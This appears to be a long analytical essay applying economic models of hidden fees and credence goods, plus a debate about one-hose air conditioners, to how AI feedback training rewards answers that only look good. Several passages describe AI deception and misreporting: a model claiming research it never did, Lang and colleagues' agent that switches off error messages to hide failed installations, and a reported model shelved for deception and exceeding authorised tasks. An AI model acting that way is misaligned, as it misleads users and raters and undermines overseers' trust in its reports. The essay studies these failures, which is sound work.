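Hotel guests get some of the hidden revenue back through cheaper rooms. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets where the visible price can't fall far enough to return hidden revenue to customers this way. American law, for example, prevents mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors, so the entry fee can't go below zero, however much a fund earns from annual charges that investors overlook.

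In their basic model, buyers ignore a hidden fee that they can't avoid, unless some firm reveals all the fees in the market. Let *f* be the lowest possible visible price, *a* the highest possible hidden fee and *c* the cost of supplying the product. Let *v* be what the product is worth to a buyer over and above the best alternative. A firm with market share *s* keeps quiet as long as

$$s\,(f + a - c) \;\geq\; v - c$$

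The left side is a firm's profit per buyer in the market when every firm hides the fee. The right side is the most the firm could earn by revealing the fees and taking the whole market, since informed buyers won't pay more than *v*.

Suppose the product costs $10 to supply, the visible price can't go below $5 and the hidden fee is $10. Four equal firms each serve a quarter of the buyers and make $5 on each sale, or $1.25 per buyer in the market. If the product is worth $12, a firm that reveals the fees can make nearly $2 per buyer instead of $1.25, so at least one firm will reveal them. If the product is worth only $8, informed buyers won't pay the $10 it costs to supply, so no firm will reveal the fees, however many competitors there are, and buyers will keep paying $15 for it.

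Bad products can therefore be more reliably profitable than good ones, because disclosing their fees would destroy the market for them. A better product may not help, because it lowers *v* for the worse one and gives that product's sellers even less reason to disclose them. Buyers who understand the fees also move to the better product, which removes a source of pressure on the worse one. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this is why expensive, actively managed funds coexist with cheap index funds, although firms that specialise in index funds, such as Vanguard, make some effort to educate investors.

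### Exposing a rival's hidden faults

Applying the hotel example to AI developers is an inference, and it requires a counterpart to the cheap room, for which effort is the best candidate. In the earlier example of a chatbot with ten units of effort, a developer that ignores accuracy can put all ten into polish, so neglecting the hidden quality frees effort for the visible one.

Suppose one developer offers that polished model, and a rival offers a balanced model with five units of each quality at the same price. Users who overlook accuracy choose the polished one. The rival then convinces them that its answers are unreliable. If an informed user can bring those answers up to the rival's level of accuracy by checking them, the choice looks like this, in the same units of value as before:

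| User | Polished model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks accuracy | 6.32, as it appears | 4.47, as it appears |
| Informed, can check at a cost of 1 | 9.80 | 8.94 |
| Informed, can check at a cost of 3 | 7.80 | 8.94 |
| Informed, cannot check | 6.32 | 8.94 |

The rival wins informed users only if the effort of checking is greater than about 1.85. A programmer who already tests all their code would probably keep the more pleasing model and let the tests catch its mistakes. The woman with the sore knee would need an appointment with a physiotherapist to check the advice, so she has good reason to switch. Competition should then do least to remove faults that informed users can easily work around, and people who don't know to check will go on suffering from them. The hotel threshold implies the same, because with a lower *e* it takes fewer myopic buyers to keep a price hidden.

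Faults that are hard to check raise a different problem. A traveller can ask Hilton what it charges for parking, but the woman can't confirm a rival's claim that her chatbot leaves out better treatments, for the same reason that she didn't notice the omission. She also knows that the rival profits if she believes it. And if the rival's own model sometimes leaves out treatments too, a campaign about omissions may give users a reason to distrust both.

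A developer could instead fix its own model and say nothing about its rivals, but then it may lose business to them, as StubHub did. A chatbot that admits uncertainty may look worse than one that sounds sure of everything, unless users already discount the confident tone. The sales-tax survey gives some reason to doubt that they would. People can know that chatbots make mistakes and still choose between two of them by how the answers read.

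The result about inferior products applies only partly to AI. A hidden fee is income for the seller, whereas a missing exercise earns a developer nothing unless leaving it out saves money or makes the answer more attractive. The way buyers sort themselves between sellers is more relevant. If informed users move to a more accurate model, a growing share of the ratings for the model they left will come from people who can't see what is wrong with its answers. Training on those ratings could make the hidden fault harder to correct, even though the market now offers a better product.

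### Raters who pay nothing and training that hides nothing

The comparison fits competition for users better than it fits the training process. Raters don't pay for answers, so they get no discount on a flawed one. Once a physiotherapist has explained the missing exercises, a rater can mark the answer down, and has no equivalent of the cheap hotel room to go back to. The curse of debiasing therefore gives a developer no reason to keep its own raters uninformed. Expertise is an ordinary expense, and the developer gets a better model in return.

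The biggest difference is intent. Gabaix and Laibson's firms know their own add-on prices and choose to hide them. Training involves no such choice, and a developer may not know its model leaves something out until it pays somebody to look. Strictly, a fault in an AI model is a shrouded attribute only if the developer has found it, could easily tell users about it and keeps quiet. Unfavourable test results that a developer withholds would qualify. Under the unraveling argument, users should then assume the worst, but they can do so only if they know the tests exist.

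Developers sometimes act on faults that users would have trouble seeing. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Users might well have missed both faults, and a rival would have struggled to prove them from outside. If hidden faults did a developer no harm, OpenAI would have had little reason to hold the model back.

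Gabaix and Laibson's theory allows for a developer holding back a faulty model, because it puts a ceiling on the add-on price. A hotel can't charge $500 for parking, because guests would refuse to pay or call a lawyer. Similarly, an AI system that deceives its users or exceeds its authority may cause an incident that nobody can overlook, and the developer would suffer some of the harm. Gabaix and Laibson also mention a competing view, from the economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff, that firms overcharge for add-ons partly out of short-sightedness and would earn more in the long run from a good reputation. A developer could hold back a model for either reason, or because its staff thought releasing it would be wrong. The ceiling implies that developers will hold back models with severe faults and release models with mild ones. Cancelled releases could support only the first part of that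 prediction. Testing the second part would require records of the minor faults that developers knew about when they released a model.

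## A disputed example from portable air conditioners

A fault can also survive without any seller hiding it, if buyers never connect it with the product. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered portable air conditioners as an example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Researchers use "takeoff" for a period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A common view held that a slow takeoff would be safer because developers would have time to notice and fix problems. Wentworth argued that time helps only with the faults people notice.

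Wentworth had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating. The top new model had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviewers had given it one star. The unit had a single hose running to the window, which he considered a serious design fault, and he found no review that mentioned the consequence.

### Where the hot air comes from

An air conditioner moves heat from indoor air to outdoor air. A two-hose portable machine draws outdoor air in through one hose, heats it and sends it back out through the other. A one-hose machine draws all its air from the room. It cools some of this air and returns it, and heats the rest and blows it out of the window. This lowers the room's pressure slightly, so outside air leaks in through gaps around the house, which engineers call infiltration. On a hot day, this air undoes part of the cooling.

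The room still gets cooler, because the exhaust is hotter than the air that replaces it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, estimated the loss in the discussion that followed:

$$\text{share of cooling lost} = \frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{inside}}}$$

The top of the fraction measures the heat that each unit of replacement air brings in, and the bottom measures the heat that each unit of exhaust carries out. With the exhaust at 130°F and the room at 70°F, the air conditioner loses a quarter of its cooling when it is 85°F outside and half when it is 100°F.

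### Christiano's reply

In a comment beneath Wentworth's post, Christiano agreed that people may paper over problems with AI instead of fixing them, even if they have a long time to do it. But he thought the air conditioner was a bad example. He put the typical loss at 25 to 30 per cent, which many buyers might reasonably accept for a machine that is easier to set up. Buying guides also discussed the loss, and the official American efficiency rating seemed to include it. Wirecutter, a product-review site, had tested both designs and usually preferred one hose. Its top pick at the time had two hoses but cost roughly three times as much as the Amazon model, and its budget pick had one.

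Christiano also distinguished the total loss from the part buyers overlook. People judge an air conditioner mainly by how cool the room gets, and much of the hot air probably enters around the window where the hose is, so they feel its effect. He guessed that the machine was only about 10 per cent worse than its owners thought. This is his best point, because a buyer who feels the weaker cooling and accepts it for convenience has not been misled.

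It doesn't fully answer Wentworth, though. An owner can feel that the room is at 75°F, but not that a second hose would have brought it down to 72.5°F. Likewise, the woman with the sore knee can tell that her chatbot's advice helped a little, but not that exercises would have helped more. Wentworth claimed that buyers who understood the problem would gladly pay for the second hose, so the argument depended on how much the hose would improve the cooling and what it would cost.

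### The preregistered test

Wentworth owned a one-hose air conditioner whose two air intakes were separate, so he could attach a second hose made of cardboard. In *Preregistration* (2022), he published his plan and predictions before running the test. He planned to cool a bedroom of about 250 square feet on a hot day, with and without the extra hose, and compare the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. He was 90 per cent confident that this difference would be at least 50 per cent larger with two hoses, and his middle estimate was a doubling.

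Christiano predicted an increase of 33 to 43 per cent, which restates his earlier estimate. A machine that loses 25 per cent of its cooling delivers 75 per cent, so recovering the loss increases its cooling by a third.

Both were wrong. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), Wentworth reported an increase of 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high. But he also measured the room with the machine off and found it 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. Neighbouring rooms were probably keeping it cool, or it was warming up very slowly. Either way, the machine caused less than half of the 18.7°F difference he measured with one hose and the fan on high.

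Wentworth therefore compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. By this measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is close to the doubling he had expected.

Commenters objected that the comparison wasn't fair. It had been 85 to 88°F outside for most of the testing, but Wentworth measured the room with the machine off in the evening, when it had cooled to 82°F outside. The room would probably have been warmer in the afternoon, so the evening figure makes the cooling look too small by the same amount in both cases, which inflates the ratio between them. One way to allow for the cooler evening is to subtract 13.1°F from each of the original differences, which gives the last two rows below.

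| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors minus indoors, low fan (preregistered) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10 per cent |
| Outdoors minus indoors, high fan (preregistered) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19 per cent |
| Cooling compared with machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96 per cent |
| Same, allowing for cooler evening, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | about 60 per cent |
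| Same, allowing for cooler evening, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28 per cent |

The doubling is weaker evidence than a preregistered result would have been, because Wentworth chose the calculation after seeing that the planned one had gone against him. He told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. Other reasonable calculations give quite different answers. His objection to the original measure is still correct, since the machine can't have caused a difference that exists when it is off. The experiment was probably too short to settle the matter under any of these measures. One commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in heating or cooling, and Wentworth's control run lasted about an hour.

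Theoretical corrections narrowed the disagreement between the two men more than the data did. The exhaust turned out to be at about 100°F with one hose, not 130°F, which roughly doubles the loss in Christiano's formula. A commenter then pointed out that houses leak air anyway, so some of the air the machine blows out would have left without it. Less extra air therefore comes in than the formula assumes, which roughly halves the loss. Humidity increases the loss, because the machine has to dry the incoming air as well as cool it. Christiano's final estimate was a loss of 35 to 40 per cent, so a second hose would add about 54 to 67 per cent. He said that his reasoning about AI probably contained many similar oversights.

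### What a second hose would cost

Wentworth had seen similar hoses on Amazon for about $20, and air conditioners like his sold for $300 to $500. He wrote that a hose at that price would be worth buying unless it improved performance by well under 30 per cent.

A commenter who had developed other consumer products thought the $20 figure was naive. A second hose might need a bigger box, which could put the product in a more expensive shipping class. A one-hose machine with a hose added would also have to compete with machines designed for two, and shoppers looking for the cheapest one-hose model would never see it. Wentworth replied that the real figure might be $40 but was still small compared with the benefit. Another commenter, who had worked on federal efficiency rules, guessed that the change would add $30 to the price of a $200 machine and increase its cooling by 25 per cent. If so,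 a buyer could get the same cooling for less money from a smaller two-hose machine. None of them had a manufacturer's figures.

One commenter counted the portable air conditioners at a large Dutch online shop and found that only 3 of 694 models had two hoses. He took this as evidence that the market was meeting people's needs, since a Dutch household may use an air conditioner for only a few days a year. But the count fits equally well with the explanation that buyers don't understand what the second hose is for.

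### The official rating

Before the federal government introduced its own test, the industry's standard test measured the air entering and leaving the machine but did not account for infiltration. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016) reported that portable air conditioners generally delivered much less cooling than that test suggested. The department's new procedure subtracted the heat that infiltration brings in.

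De' Longhi, a manufacturer, objected that this would drive one-hose machines off the market, although they were lighter, smaller and easier to move from room to room. Officials kept the adjustment but said that milder test conditions would reduce its effect. The official rating assumes an indoor temperature of 80°F and combines the cooling capacity *C* at two outdoor temperatures:

$$\text{rated cooling} = 0.2\,C_{95^\circ\text{F}} + 0.8\,C_{83^\circ\text{F}}$$

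Four-fifths of the rating therefore comes from a condition in which it is only 3°F hotter outside than inside, so infiltration hardly matters. The weighted average difference across the two conditions is 5.4°F, compared with 15°F in the hotter one.

Wentworth considered this a way of making bad machines look good. The department's reason was that mild hours are more common than very hot ones. Its staff used weather records from 44 states, counting hours between 80°F and 89°F toward the milder condition and hotter hours toward the hotter one. They then weighted the states by household survey data. Manufacturers wanted the hotter condition to count for only 2 per cent, while electric utilities and efficiency groups wanted it to count for 100 per cent because people buy these machines for hot weather.

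The department cited figures from a study of 19 portable machines in homes, which allow a partial check of its weights. The machines were cooling about 12 per cent of the time when it was 83°F outside and 18 per cent of the time at 95°F. Weighting the department's hours by this usage would raise the hotter condition's share from 20 to about 27 per cent, and the average difference from 5.4°F to 6.2°F. The official weights therefore roughly match when people use the machines. They may still not reflect what buyers care about, if an hour of cooling at 95°F is worth several at 83°F.

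The weights strongly affect how the two designs compare. Christiano found that one-hose models were rated about 15 per cent below similar two-hose models. If infiltration does not reduce a one-hose machine's cooling at 83°F, and a two-hose machine cools equally well at 83°F and 95°F, that gap implies that the one-hose machine delivers only a quarter as much cooling as the two-hose machine at 95°F. This figure is rough because real two-hose machines also lose some room air, but it shows how a modest gap in an average can hide a large gap on the hottest days, when cooling matters most.

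After introducing its 2016 test, the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for portable air conditioners in *Energy Conservation Program* (2020). The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) introduced a test that officials described as more representative, but manufacturers had to keep using the old one until new standards took effect.

### Buyers, reviewers, regulators and raters

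The Amazon reviews are good evidence that few buyers blamed their machine for drawing in hot air, but weaker evidence that buyers would have chosen differently if they had known. Chetty and colleagues tested a similar question in their experiment with sales-tax tags. Nobody in the air-conditioner debate ran the equivalent experiment of explaining infiltration to some shoppers and seeing whether more of them paid for two hoses. Two-hose manufacturers have a reason to explain infiltration, since the curse of debiasing is weak when customers can't easily work around the fault.

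Wirecutter's reviewers had instruments and a machine that could run with one hose or two. They found little difference between the two setups, but according to Wentworth they had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, where the cold air is easiest to detect. Wentworth's own test had a similar weakness, although he had designed it to detect infiltration. Experts' ability to judge a hidden quality for others depends partly on measuring the right thing.

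The regulators knew about the fault and measured it. The dispute was over how much it should count. In the earlier example of polish and accuracy, this corresponds to a weight *w* above zero but possibly below accuracy's true value. Even a well-chosen weight helps only the buyers who see the resulting figure. One participant in the debate noticed that most of Amazon's top-ranked listings still gave the older cooling figures. Christiano compared two models, and the one-hose model was 7 per cent weaker than the other by the older figure and 16 per cent weaker by the official one.

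Wentworth himself drew the parallel with AI. He argued that if people label bad outputs as good, training on their labels will select for outputs that look good to them. He also expected the problem to be worse for AI than for air conditioners, because a sufficiently capable system would pursue the appearance of quality much harder than any manufacturer does. The air conditioner example can illustrate the first claim, but it has no bearing on whether the problem would be worse for AI.

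The comparison with raters is also imperfect. Most people who review an air conditioner have tried only one, while a rater usually sees two answers side by side and may notice a difference they would miss if they saw only one. But paid raters judge answers in a few minutes and never use them, so if owners can miss a fault after a whole summer of use, raters could easily miss one too.

Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, and said before the test that it could do more to weaken his general view than to support it. Afterwards he argued that such products can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. That doesn't follow, because someone searching a market of millions of products can expect to find an example even if only one in a hundred thousand has such a fault. To learn how often feedback misses serious faults, researchers would have to choose products, or AI outputs,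 without knowing in advance whether they were faulty, and have experts examine each one.

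## Credence goods and the expert who knows more than the buyer

Someone buying an air conditioner knows what it is for, but a driver whose car won't start may not know whether it needs oil or a new engine, and has to ask the mechanic who will sell the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built their model of credence goods around this problem. Some earlier models of expert sellers looked alike but reached opposite conclusions, and they wanted to find out which assumptions were responsible.

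### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

In the model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one. He knows how likely each is, but only the expert can diagnose which one he has. The minor treatment fixes only the minor problem, while the more expensive major treatment fixes either. The customer values a successful repair at *v* and a failed one at zero.

| | Customer needs minor treatment | Customer needs major treatment |
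|---|---|---|
| Customer gets minor treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Customer gets major treatment | *v* | *v* |

The expert posts a price for each treatment before the customer decides whether to come in. After the diagnosis, she chooses which treatment to perform and which to charge for. The customer leaves satisfied in three of the four cases, but he can't tell which of the three he is in from the fact that his car works.

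An expert undertreats when she gives the minor treatment to a customer with a major problem. She overtreats when she gives the major treatment to a customer with a minor problem and the extra cost exceeds any extra benefit. She overcharges when she gives the minor treatment and bills for the major one. Overcharging by itself only moves money from the customer to the expert, but it becomes wasteful if high bills lead people to put off needed repairs.

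Customers may have two protections. Under liability, the expert can't give the minor treatment to someone who needs the major one. Under verifiability, the customer can see and prove which treatment he received, so the expert can't bill for one she didn't provide. A driver who asks a mechanic for the old part is trying to get verifiability. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but the driver will learn whether it needed replacing only if he can recognise a worn part.

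### Prices that reward the wrong treatment

Suppose the minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major one costs 6. Half of all customers have each problem, a successful repair is worth 20, and the diagnosis is free. Customers can see which treatment they get, but the expert isn't liable if it fails. Her choice of treatment then depends on her profit margin on each one.

| Prices (minor, major) | Margins (minor, major) | Treatment provided | Customer's average gain | Expert's average profit | Total |
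|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 5 and 1 | Minor for everyone | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 and 4 | Major for everyone | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | Whichever the customer needs | 13 | 3 | 16 |

Prices of 7 and 7 reward undertreatment, and prices of 4 and 10 reward overtreatment. At 5 and 9 she earns the same either way, so she has no reason to ignore her own diagnosis. In general, the motive for giving the wrong treatment disappears when

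$$p_{\text{minor}} - c_{\text{minor}} = p_{\text{major}} - c_{\text{major}}$$

where *p* is the price of a treatment and *c* is its cost.

The expert has reason to choose honest prices, even though the ones in the table earn her the least, because customers can work out from the price list how she will behave and will pay more for a diagnosis they can trust. An expert without rivals could charge 8 and 12 instead of 4 and 10, which would raise her profit from 4 to 6 and still leave her customers with an average gain of 10. Competition would push her prices down to 2 and 6, where both margins are zero and therefore still equal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see possible evidence of equal margins in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for every job.

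They prove that such a market works without fraud under three conditions:

- Customers are alike, both in their chance of having the major problem and in how much they value a repair.
- A customer who has had a diagnosis stays with the same expert, usually because repeating the diagnosis elsewhere would be expensive.
- Customers are protected by verifiability, liability or both.

If customers differ, an expert with market power may treat some groups honestly and others badly. For example, she can sell a careful diagnosis to people who probably have a minor problem and sell everyone else the major treatment at a bargain price without really diagnosing them.

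The proof also assumes that customers know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. It further assumes that an expert who earns the same from each treatment will choose the right one. In a 2011 laboratory experiment they ran with Sutter, using human sellers, verifiability helped much less than the theory predicts.

### When the customer sees only the result

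Suppose instead that the expert is liable for fixing the problem, but the customer can't see what she did. The prices are still 5 and 9, and the customer has a minor problem. An honest expert earns 3. If she carries out the major treatment unnecessarily and bills for it, she also earns 3. But if she carries out the minor treatment and bills for the major one, she earns 7, so she overcharges. She has no reason to overtreat, since she can charge for the extra work without doing it.

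Customers expect this and look only at the higher price. Competing experts therefore charge one flat price for any repair, here the average cost of 4, so they cannot overcharge by misstating the repair on the bill. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a similar market with language models as both experts and customers. When experts were liable but customers could not see their work, the experts always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a preference for equal outcomes.

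A flat price is vulnerable to second opinions. Suppose each diagnosis now costs the customer 1. A garage that does only minor repairs, for slightly less than 3, can attract every driver on a first visit and send those with major problems elsewhere. The flat-price garages are left with the expensive cases and have to raise their price to 6. Even after competition lowers the price of a minor repair to 2, drivers spend 5.5 on average, up from 5, because half of them now pay for two diagnoses.

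The remaining temptation, and the prices that remove it, depend on which protections the customer has:

| Protection | What the expert is tempted to do | Prices that remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | Undertreat or overtreat | Equal margins |
| Liability only | Overcharge | One flat price |
| Both | Overtreat | A margin on the minor treatment at least as large as on the major one |
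| Neither | Undertreat and overcharge | None |

The right prices depend on which protections the customer has. Prices of 7 and 7 lead to undertreatment if the customer is protected only by verifiability, but they are safe if he also has liability. Taxi passengers have both protections, because the meter records the distance and they pay on arrival. The driver can still take a detour, so fares usually include a fixed charge, which gives the driver a reason to finish the trip and find another passenger.

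With neither protection, the market may disappear. If 95 per cent of customers had the major problem, a minor treatment would be worth only 1 to them on average, less than it costs to provide. Customers who expected the minor treatment would stay away, even though a proper repair would be worth far more than its cost.

### From price lists to rewards

Applying this model to feedback training is an inference. The reward for an answer stands in for the price of the treatment, and the computation or words the answer uses stand in for its cost. The inference also assumes that training favours whatever earns the most reward for the computation or words used, as the expert favours the treatment with the larger margin.

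A flat reward for any answer that looks acceptable is like charging 7 for either treatment. If a quick answer takes 2 units of effort and a carefully researched one takes 6, training will favour quick answers even to hard questions. The woman who asks about her sore knee gets the standard advice to rest it, whether she has a mild strain or a torn cartilage. This should happen mainly when training discourages effort, for instance because the developer penalises long answers or limits computation. Otherwise, a flat reward gives no particular reason for shallow work.

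A reward that rises with length is like charging 4 for a minor treatment and 10 for a major one. If each extra paragraph raises the reward on net, training will favour long answers even to simple questions, and this padding is a form of overtreatment.

Raters may also reward answers that describe a lot of work. A chatbot can easily say that it compared the guidelines of three medical bodies, whether or not it opened any of them. If raters can't check, rewarding reported effort should produce claims of work the model never did, which is the counterpart of overcharging. Raters could identify the false claims if they had a log of the model's searches. But if they still preferred answers that involved more searches, training could produce real searches that nobody needed, just as a mechanic who can't overcharge has a reason to overtreat.

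A developer could try to imitate equal margins by making the reward for a researched answer exactly 4 higher than the reward for a quick one. This would remove the incentive to favour either kind of answer, but it wouldn't reward choosing the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert is honest, and there is no obvious justification for assuming the same of a language model. A small extra reward for choosing the right amount of work would be enough, but someone would have to be able to judge that amount. The market result about honesty doesn't carry over either, because customers can read a garage's prices and go elsewhere, whereas users of a chatbot never see the rewards used to train it.

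Outcome checks are closer to what economists call liability than to what they call verifiability, even though AI researchers often describe the rewards as verifiable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish between proving what an expert did (verifiability) and proving whether it worked (liability). Running a program's tests can show that a model's repair failed, but not whether the model rewrote ten files when one would have been enough, or whether it did the review it describes. A complete record of what the model did is closer to verifiability.

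A fixed reward for passing the tests is like a flat price under liability, since neither extra work nor invented work increases it. If more effort lowers the net payoff, such a reward should produce the solution that passes with the least effort. This is good only if the tests cover everything that matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a badly repaired item may work for a while before it fails. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole.

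### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a formal counterpart to these ideas in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied what feedback training produces when the AI sees everything that happens and the rater sees only part of it. In their examples, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps) installs software while the rater reads a log.

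The rater doesn't ignore what is missing from the log. From what it contains, the rater estimates how likely each possible course of events is, and judges the agent's work by its average value under those estimates. Training then maximises this apparent value. For any one course of events, the rater may overestimate the true value, underestimate it or get it right. Averaged over everything an agent does,

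$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

If the way of doing the task that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best way. By the equation, it must increase the rater's overestimates, reduce the rater's underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as increasing overestimates while appearing to do better. They define overjustification as reducing underestimates while actually doing worse, which happens when an agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. They prove that training on partial views must produce at least one of the two whenever the behaviour it selects is not truly the best, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

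*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for agents that people judge by final outcomes: worse behaviour can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation errors as it loses in true value.

An example from Lang and colleagues shows both failures. An agent has installed one program, which is worth 1, and can try to install a second. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off the error messages during the second installation, in which case a failure subtracts a further 1. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the first or hid a failure.

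The table gives the average true and apparent values in two cases. In the trusting case, the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure. In the suspicious case, the installation succeeds one time in ten, and the rater thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure.

| What the agent does | Trusting: true | Trusting: apparent | Suspicious: true | Suspicious: apparent |
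|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the second program and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the first program | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the trusting case, training selects the agent that hides errors, though showing them would be better. An open failure is worth −4 to the rater. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater averages that with the possibility that the agent stopped early, which is worth 1, and so values it at −2. Raising the rater's estimate in this way is called deceptive inflation. Showing errors becomes the better strategy only if the rater is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on the choices of an artificial rater, the agents switched strategies where the theory predicted.

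In the suspicious case, the agent should stop after the first program. But stopping would look like hiding a failure, so training selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail and openly reports the errors. This is overjustification, and it leaves the rater accurately informed about a bad decision.

Lang and colleagues also give an example close to overcharging. A successful installation leaves no message in the log, and the rater is 90 per cent confident that no message means success. An agent that skips the installation appears to earn a reward of 5.5 but actually earns 1, whereas one that attempts it would earn 3 on average. If the rater instead tends to assume that no message means the agent skipped the work, training can favour long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read.

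Matching deceptive inflation and overjustification to the economists' three kinds of fraud is again an inference. Undertreatment and overcharging are usually deceptive inflation, because the rater gives credit for work that was poor or never happened. Overtreatment is deceptive inflation when padding makes a weak answer look thorough, and overjustification when the answer gives a tedious but accurate account of good work.

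The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds whatever looks best. It also depends on the rater not knowing how the agent generally behaves. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true values would be equal on average if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. Customers in the credence-goods model come close to this, since they can predict the expert's behaviour from her prices, but someone rating a chatbot has no comparable price list.

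The analysis stops when the rater gives a judgment. *RLHS* (2025) criticises it for leaving out what happens to users afterwards, such as the decisions they make based on what they were told.

### Raters who see everything and still miss the fault

The rater who overlooked the missing exercises had read both answers about the knee in full, but lacked medical knowledge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extended the earlier work to cases like this one. They describe an output by its features and let the rater be wrong about which features it has:

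$$\text{rater's score} = \sum_i b_i\,r_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i f_i\,r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how much of feature *i* the output really has, $b_i$ is how much the rater believes it has, and $r_i$ is how much the rater cares about that feature.

In their example, a rater judges pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw that the rater doesn't notice. If the rater never notices a flaw in any piece, $b_i$ is always zero for that feature, and the scores are equally consistent with the rater hating security flaws, not caring about them or liking them. A system inferring the rater's values from the scores could conclude that flaws are desirable.

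One noticed flaw can be enough to correct a rating that missed the same flaw elsewhere. Suppose a rater gives 4 to a piece of working code that seems safe and −6 to a similar piece with a visible flaw. The difference implies that the flaw lowers this rater's score by 10 points. If the developer knows that the first piece has the same flaw, they can correct its rating from 4 to −6.

The correction requires knowing both what the code contains and what the rater thinks it contains. A developer who knew both would hardly need the rater's score. Lang and Forré suggest getting this information from the internal workings of a large pretrained model, but leave testing the idea to future work.

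Even knowing exactly what the rater believes may not be enough. Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the rater's limited view in four simulated cases. The agent learned the best behaviour in three, but in the trusting case above it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has switched off the error messages, so the rater's choices could not reveal what the rater thought of switching them off.

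### Whether the model must know the better answer

Unlike a dishonest mechanic, a chatbot may not know what it has left out, which seems to weaken the comparison with credence goods.

The price lists suggest that this matters less than it appears to. At prices of 7 and 7, the expert gives everyone the minor treatment, and at 4 and 10 she gives everyone the major one. She doesn't use her diagnosis in either case, so a garage that couldn't diagnose anything would do the same. Her knowledge makes a difference at 5 and 9, where the right treatment varies by customer. By analogy, badly set rewards could produce shallow or padded answers even from a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones, but well-set rewards would produce good answers only if the model can tell them apart.

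Lang and colleagues assume that the AI sees everything, but in their main example it doesn't need to know how the task will turn out. It switches off error messages before trying the installation, so it can't yet know whether there will be any errors to hide. Training favours this because the resulting logs look better on average. Their definition of deception therefore requires false beliefs that raise the score, but not an intention to mislead.

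Economists usually separate fraud from error. *Doing Less for More* (2025) calls undertreatment strategic when the expert intends it and non-strategic when it follows from a wrong diagnosis. In its model, more frequent diagnostic errors increase both undertreatment and overtreatment in markets where few experts are honest. Where nearly all experts are honest, more frequent errors reduce both, because customers trust recommendations less and the few dishonest experts have to be more truthful to persuade them. Suspicion doesn't always help. In the software example, it led the agent to attempt an installation that would probably fail.

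Developers most need to distinguish fraud from error when they choose a remedy. If a chatbot leaves strengthening exercises out of its advice, the developer can ask it directly what a physiotherapist would prescribe for the same symptoms. If it then describes suitable exercises, it had the relevant knowledge, and a better reward might be enough to bring that knowledge into ordinary answers. If it can't describe them, feedback training has almost nothing to reinforce, and the model needs better information first. False claims about work are a simpler case, because a model that reports reading three guidelines usually has a record of its own searches in the text it is working from and needs no medical knowledge to report them correctly.

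## What audits of garages, taxis and clinics found

A mechanic who overlooks a loose battery cable may be careless, or may be hoping to sell the customer a new starter motor. Economists have studied such cases by posing as customers. They bring in a car with faults they planted, or take a taxi ride whose correct fare they can calculate, then compare what the expert does with what the job required.

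### Garages in the United States and Germany

The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru and drained some of its coolant. He then took the car to garages, said that it sometimes failed to start, and asked for a thorough inspection. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives the results of 40 visits. Only 27 garages found the loose cable, and only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need.

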